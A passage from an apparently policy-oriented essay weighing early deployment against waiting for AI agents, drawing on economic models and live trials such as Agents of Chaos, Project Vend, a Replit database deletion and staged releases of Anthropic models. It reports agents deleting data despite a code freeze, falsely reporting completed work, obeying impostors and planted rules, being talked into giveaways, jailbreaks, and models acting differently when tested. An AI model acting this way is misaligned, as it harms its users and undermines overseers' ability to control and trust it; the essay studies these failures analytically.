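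Learning by waiting doesn't justify delay by itself. An office that could remove the agent should adopt it at 20 percent whether it learns by use or by waiting, because it could act on the test results once they came. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly also depends on a serious chance that adoption can't be reversed. Being able to remove the agent matters even more to an office that learns by use, since it raises the office's limit from 15 to 39 percent.

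In practice, people can use an agent while it is still being tested in a laboratory. Suppose the surveyors could adopt a removable agent while the supplier kept testing it. If the tests would find existing harm half the time, full adoption now would be best up to about 38 percent, almost as high as with no laboratory. If the tests would find it nine times in ten, the limit would fall to about 27 percent, because the surveyors would learn little more by using the agent. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much laboratories miss, which can't be settled with a model and is discussed in the next section.

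Measures that reduce the damage also make learning less urgent. If backups halved the damage to $2,000, the surveyors could expect to gain $400 in six months even at a 30 percent chance of harm, so using the agent would be worthwhile even if they learned nothing from it. Gans finds that where people learn by use, preparing for harm can partly replace discovering it quickly. He suggests that governments invest in cybersecurity and in trusted records that nobody can alter, and fund research on other AI designs so that people have alternatives.

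All of these limits assume that the decision-maker counts the damage to everybody, but firms often count only part of it. If half of the $4,000 fell on clients and the surveyors ignored that half, then under learning by waiting they would adopt an irreversible agent at any chance of harm below 41 percent, when the limit should be 19 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

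### Testing on a small group

Oddly, Gans's model implies that the office should give a removable agent all of its mail or none of it. Yet in a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development. The all-or-nothing result comes from his assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use, so an agent handling a tenth of the mail has a tenth of the chance of revealing harm.

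That assumption understates how likely a small trial is to expose a common fault. Suppose the office handles 60,000 messages in six months and a faulty agent leaks one file in every 2,000, as in the earlier example. A trial on a tenth of the mail would then have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. At a 35 percent chance of harm, the trial would gain almost $500 on average, compared with $185 for full adoption. The trial would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was below 70 percent, or below 59 percent if the office could never take that tenth of the mail back from the agent. But if the agent leaked one file in 60,000 messages, the trial would have only about a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault, roughly as Gans assumes.

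In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can release an AI system to a limited group in the first period, which they call beta testing. They assume that each additional tester adds less to the chance of learning something. They also assume that the developer is more optimistic than society about harm to other people and bears little of that harm itself.

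The developer and the planner both want to release the system at once if everyone is fairly sure that it is safe, and both want to test it if everyone is very unsure. In between, the developer would release it to everyone, although society would be better off with a test. After a test, the developer would also keep selling some systems that the planner would withdraw.

Economists usually deal with harm to others by taxing it, but a tax on actual damage has too little effect on a developer who expects to cause none. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows immediate release or limits the system to a test group, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely or must withdraw it. In their model, this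 rule leads to the best result for society even if the regulator never learns what the developer believes.

That conclusion is stronger than the one Guerreiro and colleagues reached in a paper they first circulated in 2023 and revised in September 2024. In that earlier model, the developer also chose how novel a system to build, and could choose one that was too risky even though a regulator controlled testing and release. The 2026 version starts with a finished system, so this problem doesn't arise. A real regulator would still face it, since developers choose what to build.

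The earlier paper also shows that testing can justify choosing a more novel system. In one numerical example, a planner who had to release the system to everyone at once would choose a novelty level of 0.16, while one who could test it first would choose 10.7. These figures apply only to the example, but the reasoning is sound, because a planner who can withdraw a system that fails can take a bigger risk in choosing it.

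This depends on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, and conclude that the regulator should allow systems with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. That leaves out irreversible releases that are small. In Gans's model, a partial release can be worthwhile even if nobody can undo it, because the planner can still refuse to expand it.

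Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a test group. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations before any wider release. It also wanted those organisations to use the model to secure their own software, so the release was not purely a test. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, while the proposed rule is meant for developers who would not.

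### Pilots as a third option

The value of a pilot can also lie in what it teaches the organisation about itself. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that is unsure how good next year's AI will be. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, and his model leaves out harm to others. The firm has three options:

- Deploy now, and earn money at once from a system that may capture only part of later improvements.
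- Run a pilot, which costs a little and earns nothing yet but builds skills the firm can use next year.
- Wait, and decide next year with no new skills.

Greater uncertainty about next year's AI makes both waiting and a pilot more valuable, since the firm can take advantage of a good surprise and ignore a bad one. The added uncertainty doesn't change the average value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds add more to the value of later deployment than the pilot costs.

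In one of Tewari's examples, the installed system can capture a fifth of future improvements. A pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098, in arbitrary units. If the system can capture four-fifths, the value of deployment rises to 0.358, making it the best choice. The surveyors could likewise capture more of future improvements by keeping their filing rules in a document that any agent can read, instead of in one agent's memory.

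A pilot that taught them only the quirks of this year's agent would lose most of its value when the supplier replaced the model, but one that left them with 200 difficult test messages and a clear idea of who should check what would remain useful. Tewari also advises firms to decide beforehand which results would lead them to deploy the system and which would make them abandon it, because otherwise a pilot can continue for years without a decision.

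In Tewari's model, however, a pilot always builds a known amount of skill and can't reveal that the technology is dangerous. He lists this among the model's limitations. The model explains why a firm might run a pilot before committing, but not how much danger the pilot may expose clients to.

### Where the models stop

All the formulas for harm require values for μ and d. Under ignorance the surveyors have no figures to try, but under uncertainty they can try a range. If a leak would do $40,000 of damage instead of $4,000, the limit for reversible learning by use falls from 39 percent to just under 5 percent, and the limit for irreversible learning by use falls from 15 percent to a little over 1 percent. They could then ask a security specialist whether the chance of a leak could plausibly be that high.

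The rule for learning from an uneventful trial also fails when people might not recognize harm. In Gans's model, harm that people discover is unmistakable, and half the mail gives a 50 percent chance of discovering it. If the surveyors would recognize only one fault in five when it appeared, a trial on half the mail without any sign of trouble would lower their belief from 30 percent to only about 28 percent, instead of 18. If they had no idea what to look for, the trial might not lower their belief at all. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Koh and Sanguanmoo on regulators who don't know how firms learn. That work supports limits on use that change as evidence comes in, but those regulators would still need to recognize the evidence.

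The models of learning by use also assume that people will survive to apply what they learn, but people might not survive the catastrophes that Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

The four limits for full adoption come in the same order whatever the figures, as long as the damage exceeds the benefit and the laboratory misses some of the harm. The limit is highest for reversible use and lowest for irreversible use. Even if the surveyors have no idea how likely their agent is to harm someone, making it easier to remove raises the highest chance of harm at which using it would still be worthwhile, provided they would notice the harm.

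## What live trials of agents reveal that tests miss

Gans's case for adopting early and Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting both depend on how much people can learn about a technology without using it. For AI agents, the clearest way to find out would be to test one thoroughly in the laboratory, put it to work, and count the failures that appeared only in use. Agents of Chaos and Project Vend, two live trials with detailed public records, did not include such a count. But they describe many individual failures, and we can ask whether laboratory tests could have found each one first.

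### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent ran around the clock on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server. It kept its memory in files, could run commands on the machine through a shell, and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program whose public release a later section covers.

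Each agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent the agents ordinary requests or tried to make them misbehave, and found at least ten significant security breaches. The study presents eleven cases. The ninth is a success, and the last took place after the two weeks ended.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. A secret | An agent disabled its own mail client to protect a secret, which stayed in the mailbox |
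| 2. Requests from non-owners | Agents carried out most of them, and one handed over a list of 124 emails |
| 3. Private data | An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it |
| 4. Loops | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| 5. Storage | Agents kept ever-growing records, and about ten large emails overwhelmed the mail server |
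| 6. Politics | The model provider's system repeatedly cut off an agent's answers on sensitive topics |
| 7. Guilt | After a real privacy mistake, an agent made larger and larger concessions and agreed to leave its own server |
| 8. An impostor | An agent obeyed a false owner and deleted its memory and instruction files |
| 9. Cooperation | One agent helped another learn to download research papers |
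| 10. Planted rules | An agent followed an outsider's rules, removed people from the chat server and passed the rules on |
| 11. A false accusation | An agent emailed a false accusation against a named person to all its contacts |

In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a made-up password to keep secret, then wanted the email containing it deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. After the researcher confirmed this twice, the agent cut itself off from its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still on the mail provider's website. If the surveyors remove their agent's delete function to protect their files, the agent may still do damage by other means. The agent in the study lacked that function but had a shell, and it did more damage than deleting one email would have.

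In the fourth case, a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. The nine-day conversation began with a similarly small request and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel. The loss was modest, but nothing in the agents' instructions would have ended the conversation.

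People can also misread a live trial. A person was stepping in every few messages to keep two agents talking, but an owner thought the agents were answering each other endlessly and shut one of them down. This incident led the researchers to investigate loops, and they later set up a real one on purpose.

In several cases, agents gave false reports of what they had done. In the seventh case, the same agent that had supposedly deleted the secret announced more than a dozen times that it would stop replying, then answered the next person who wrote. An owner who trusts such reports may base further decisions on false information, so the surveyors should check the mailbox itself as well as the agent's account of what it did.

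Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. An agent refused to spread hidden commands to other agents, even after more than 14 variations on one approach. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored mail. Two agents rejected a claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, but they checked it by sending a question to one of those accounts. In the fifth, an agent warned another that a researcher's request looked suspicious, and the second agent became more cautious.

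### What the study leaves open

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, and one example is enough to show that. They did not estimate how often the failures occur, and nobody can work this out from their cases, because they did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

People started most of the agents' actions. The software was meant to let the agents work by themselves at set times, but scheduled tasks often failed to run. An upgrade during the study fixed some of the faults, but the agents still seldom acted without detailed instructions. The study therefore provides little evidence about an agent that works alone overnight, as the surveyors' agent does. Newer models have also replaced both models in the study, and may do better or worse.

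It is also unclear how much of this laboratory tests would have missed. OWASP, a software security organisation, had published a list of ten common vulnerabilities in 2025, and Shapira and colleagues note that five of them match failures in their study. Specialists already expected agents to leak information and obey planted instructions. Laboratory tests have become more realistic too. OpenAgentSafety, which the study discusses, gives agents real tools inside a sandbox and has more than 350 tasks, some with hostile users.

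Other failures would have been hard to test for in advance. One agent treated its own earlier messages in a shared channel as coming from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. In the impostor case, several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded by starting a new private conversation. A fixed test might have recorded the early refusals and passed the agent.

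People who favor early deployment can point out that these surprises came from open-ended contact with real people, but Nageswaran used the same study to argue for a pause. The study partly supports both positions, because the researchers learned from live use while keeping most of the damage on machines they controlled. Some of the damage still spread beyond those machines. One agent named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and the false accusation reached everyone on an agent's mailing list.

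### An AI shopkeeper

When an agent runs a shop, its mistakes can be measured in money. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic's staff. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, stocked the shelves.

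The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave staff a 25 percent discount, although nearly all of its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes in quantity and pricing them below cost.

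Over two days, the agent also described a conversation with an employee who did not exist and said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

Anthropic's December update, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which raised prices and lengthened waits but made the agent's promises more realistic. Anthropic counts this check among the most useful changes. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London.

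A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite this agent, and notes that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. A third agent, which made only branded goods, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate.

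Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions during the trial, so these results don't show how much each change helped. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, because staff grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Some of the new failures would have been very hard for a test designer to foresee. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The trial revealed this problem only because someone involved knew the law. The agent also responded to an employee's report of thefts from the refrigerator by offering to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

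Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system, partly because its own staff had lost interest in breaking it. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Months of use by friendly colleagues had not made the agent safe to use with outsiders determined to manipulate it. Project Deal, Anthropic's later test of agents in online commerce, calls for the same caution because its participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

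### Larger shops and an old fault

Andon Labs has moved on to businesses with employees and public customers. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini and had a $21,000 budget. Within about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and the agent had spent more than $16,000, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Part of that went on setting up the business, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

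The Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

Andon Labs blames some of the odd orders on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no record of it in view. The agent running the company's San Francisco store had a similar problem. It fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

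*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more impressed by the original vending machine and doubts that people could run it much better now. But when about 25 journalists at Fortune tried a related agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then bought everything the night before the goods were due. It also refused requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter, so it was better at resisting tricks than at keeping records. Petersson said such agents do well with a single task but struggle with many at once.

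Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs built before the first office shop opened, had already shown this weakness. In it, models run an imaginary vending business for a long time. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. On memory failures, the live trials mostly showed how a known fault harms a real business, and that later agents still had it. They revealed more new information when the agents dealt with people who joked, lied or knew the law.

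### A fault found without deployment

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) traced much of the cause of a serious fault without exposing any patients or customers to it. They compared a single agent with a team of nine doing the same work, in which one agent divided the task among the other eight.

In their main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents learned from 400 artificial patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals,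 so the result showed which one the agents had sacrificed.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. Among 28 patients with sepsis, that means missing 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A supplier therefore can't assume that a team will behave as well as its members do alone, or that good results on one task will carry over to the next.

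To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to repair it. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. Each agent in a team did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to others. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after 1960s experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present.

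The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent responsible for the whole program, which could change anyone's work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In Agents of Chaos, one agent's warning did make another more careful, but that was a single episode. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most of their arrangements about 30 times with each model, so their result is a better guide to how often agents will protect one another.

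A hospital could never have run this experiment on real patients, because it required the agents to make potentially fatal mistakes repeatedly. The study is limited because it used only Anthropic's models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap much less well in the news task.

The study also suggests that tests miss some problems because of how they are designed. Testing these models one at a time would have missed the problem, but researchers could find it in a laboratory once they thought to test them in teams. They didn't need a deployment to think of this, since an earlier laboratory study had found the gap and psychologists had described something similar in people. The surveyors should ask whether their supplier tested the whole product or only the model inside it.

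### The rule of three

Even a well-designed test that finds no failures leaves some doubt. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every run, and that one run does not affect another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 invoice messages without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 3,000.

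The last column of the table applies each rate to the thousand offices of the earlier example, which together handle 10 million messages a month.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

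These rates are upper limits, so the true rates may be far lower. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough if the harm is a misfiled message, but if it is a death, people need other evidence, such as evidence that a barrier would stop the harm even when the agent fails.

They can also search for failures deliberately, as Agents of Chaos did. Twenty people looking for weak points may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary use would reveal once in a million messages. Such a search does not give a failure rate, though, because the searchers pick situations where the agent is most likely to fail.

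The rule of three also requires future runs to resemble past ones. If the surveyors' 3,000 clean messages came from the same 30 clients, and the agent fails only with a certain kind of client, the trial is closer to 30 runs than to 3,000. The agent could still fail with about one new client in ten.

Attackers are the clearest reason a trial may not predict what happens in later use, because they don't send messages at random. If one wording in a million makes the agent give away a file, an ordinary trial will almost certainly miss it, but a thief who discovers that wording can send it to every office that uses the agent. In Project Vend, by contrast, the staff lost interest, which could have made the agent look safer than it was.

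### The evidence dilemma

Governments must make decisions about AI before such doubts are settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks emerges. A government that acts early may commit to measures that turn out not to work, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

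The international report also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens in use. One reason is that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests. A live trial partly avoids this problem, but only if the model has no sign that it is in a trial.

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but it can arise even when a technology stays easy to change. Evidence about agents can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Anthropic changed the model behind Claudius during Project Vend, and the models in Agents of Chaos had successors within months.

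A small live trial can keep up with these changes when the faults are common. At 10,000 messages a month, the surveyors would have 3,000 runs in nine days, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 while the same model was still in service. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million messages would take one office 25 years. For harms that rare, they have to decide without a measured rate, and whether anyone could limit or undo the damage matters more.

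## Whether the harm can be contained and undone

Even if the surveyors can't measure how often their agent fails, they can contain it so that a failure does less harm. Some harms are much easier to undo than others. The table covers four things that are hard to reverse. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| What resists reversal | Containment beforehand | Repair afterwards | What people can't undo |
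|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data | Keep the agent away from the live copy | Restore a backup | The loss of work done since the backup |
| Disclosed information | Keep secrets out of the agent's reach | Change passwords and account numbers | The disclosure of facts nobody can change, such as a diagnosis |
| Released software or model weights | Run the system only on the developer's servers | Publish a safer version | The spread of copies whose owners keep the old version |
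| Dependence on the agent | Keep staff in practice and records in ordinary files | Retrain people or change supplier | The time and money lost in the meantime |

Dependence on the agent makes adoption harder to reverse, which in Gans's model is a reason for more caution.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "destroyed months of work" and rated the damage 95 out of 100 for severity.

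The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. He tried a rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

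This was the opposite of the mistake in Agents of Chaos, where an agent wrongly reported that a secret was permanently gone. The surveyors should test whether they can undo a deletion by restoring a backup before they need one.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change live data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Over the weekend, his engineers began automatically separating the development database from the live one. According to Fortune, Replit also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike the automatic separation, the planning mode protects only customers who turn it on.

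A rollback can also remove things worth keeping. The Stack quotes a warning that rolling back also removes later edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. If the surveyors restored Monday night's mailbox on Wednesday, they would lose Tuesday's mail unless they had saved it elsewhere.

Lemkin was also fortunate that Replit kept earlier versions for him. Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about recovering from AI errors, describes a similar case from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was just trying it out. People who run an agent on their own computers usually have only the backups they made themselves.

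### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenClaw, the open-source program behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, put agents on many personal computers. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project drew two million visitors and millions of installations within a few days. Shapira and colleagues explain that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all of the computer's files, stored passwords and services. The program also prompts each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention, so an agent may keep working after its owner has forgotten it.

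Users extend their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs, and share thousands of these skills online. The programmer Simon Willison warned in January 2026 that a skill could steal its user's cryptocurrency. He also picked OpenClaw as the software most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht and his own OpenClaw agent then built Moltbook, a discussion site where only agents were supposed to post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents five days after Schlicht began work on it. Shapira and colleagues put the number of registered agents at 2.6 million within the first weeks.

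Those figures greatly overstate how many people were involved. When the site listed 1.6 million agents, researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, according to Fortune (2026). Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. A simple limit on registrations would have prevented that.

Nagli also accessed the owners' email addresses and the agents' private messages, and he could rewrite any post on the site. An attacker with the same access could have added hidden instructions to posts, exposing every agent that read them. Nagli helped Moltbook fix the vulnerabilities, which stopped further leaks but could not retrieve any data an attacker might already have copied.

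Schlicht could have shut Moltbook down, because it was a single site, but nobody could do the same to OpenClaw. Its developers could publish a safer version, but each owner had to install it. The companies that supply language models could stop many copies at once by refusing to serve OpenClaw agents, but the owners could then switch to a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2.5.

The open release did help people learn. Shapira and colleagues could examine how the program worked without asking a company for access, and anyone could read what they found. But van de Poel's conditions require people to scale up deliberately and to be able to stop, and OpenClaw reached millions of installations before researchers finished their first studies of it. By then, their warnings could protect only the owners who heard about them and acted on them.

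### What staged access bought

Anthropic took nearly the opposite course with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model on servers that it or its partners controlled, and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

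Anthropic wanted the delay to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. It also wanted time to develop safeguards for a wider release, which it would try first on a less dangerous model. It did not expect the advantage to last, and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

The model quickly found flaws that years of testing had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws, but most other fixes took longer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of only 97 fixes, or about 6 percent, according to its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes.

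Among 530 of the more serious flaws, maintainers had repaired 75, and the average repair took two weeks, according to Resilient Cyber. That average excludes flaws not yet repaired, so the typical wait must have been longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A head start helps only if people can make repairs in that time, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not let them check. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details. It explains that the industry customarily waits 90 days after discovering a flaw before describing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update first. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic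 hash, a short code that will later prove it already had the details. The hash will eventually help outsiders check Anthropic's honesty, but they could not use it in May to judge how serious the flaws were.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. If other developers had stayed on the earlier trend, restricting the model could have provided several months of protection against its ability to build attacks.

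Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If ordinary models were already good at finding flaws, restricting Mythos Preview denied attackers less than Anthropic suggested, and defenders outside the project had less reason to wait for access.

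On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Even a flaw reported on the project's first day would still have been within the usual 90-day disclosure period, so containing any harm depended heavily on the new safeguards.

### Recalling a model

After Project Glasswing, which had limited who could use the model, Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5 but limited what it would do. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers (distillation), and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic worried that a distilled copy might lack safeguards, and it could not switch that copy off. It gave trusted defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the restrictions on hacking.

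Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and found none. Anthropic acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. It also said that ruling them out completely is probably impossible. It therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks the classifiers had missed.

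At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both new models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

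Anthropic could therefore recall its model within hours and repair its safeguards within weeks, whereas no one could do either for every copy of OpenClaw. But switching off a model doesn't erase what people have already obtained from it. It also didn't make these abilities unavailable, since in Anthropic's tests weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic disputed the order, so it had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models can check it.

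The recall also showed how a safety measure can hurt people who depend on an agent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to examine how deeply they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep their businesses running. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so few could have depended on it completely. A 19-day suspension would be much harder on the surveyors if they had used the same agent for two years, the clerk had left, and nobody else understood the filing. They could prepare by working without the agent for a day every few months.

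Developers have continued to release their most dangerous capabilities in stages. In September, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced its single restricted group with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

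### Discoveries

Nobody can take back a discovery once other people understand it. Cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages and payments, is an extreme case because one discovery may affect systems worldwide.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish both with little danger because neither affected a system in use.

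On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not describe the weaknesses, but said the public was in no immediate danger. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

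The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued the day before, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), that people should be careful about disclosing such discoveries but should not slow the research. She doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", and thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

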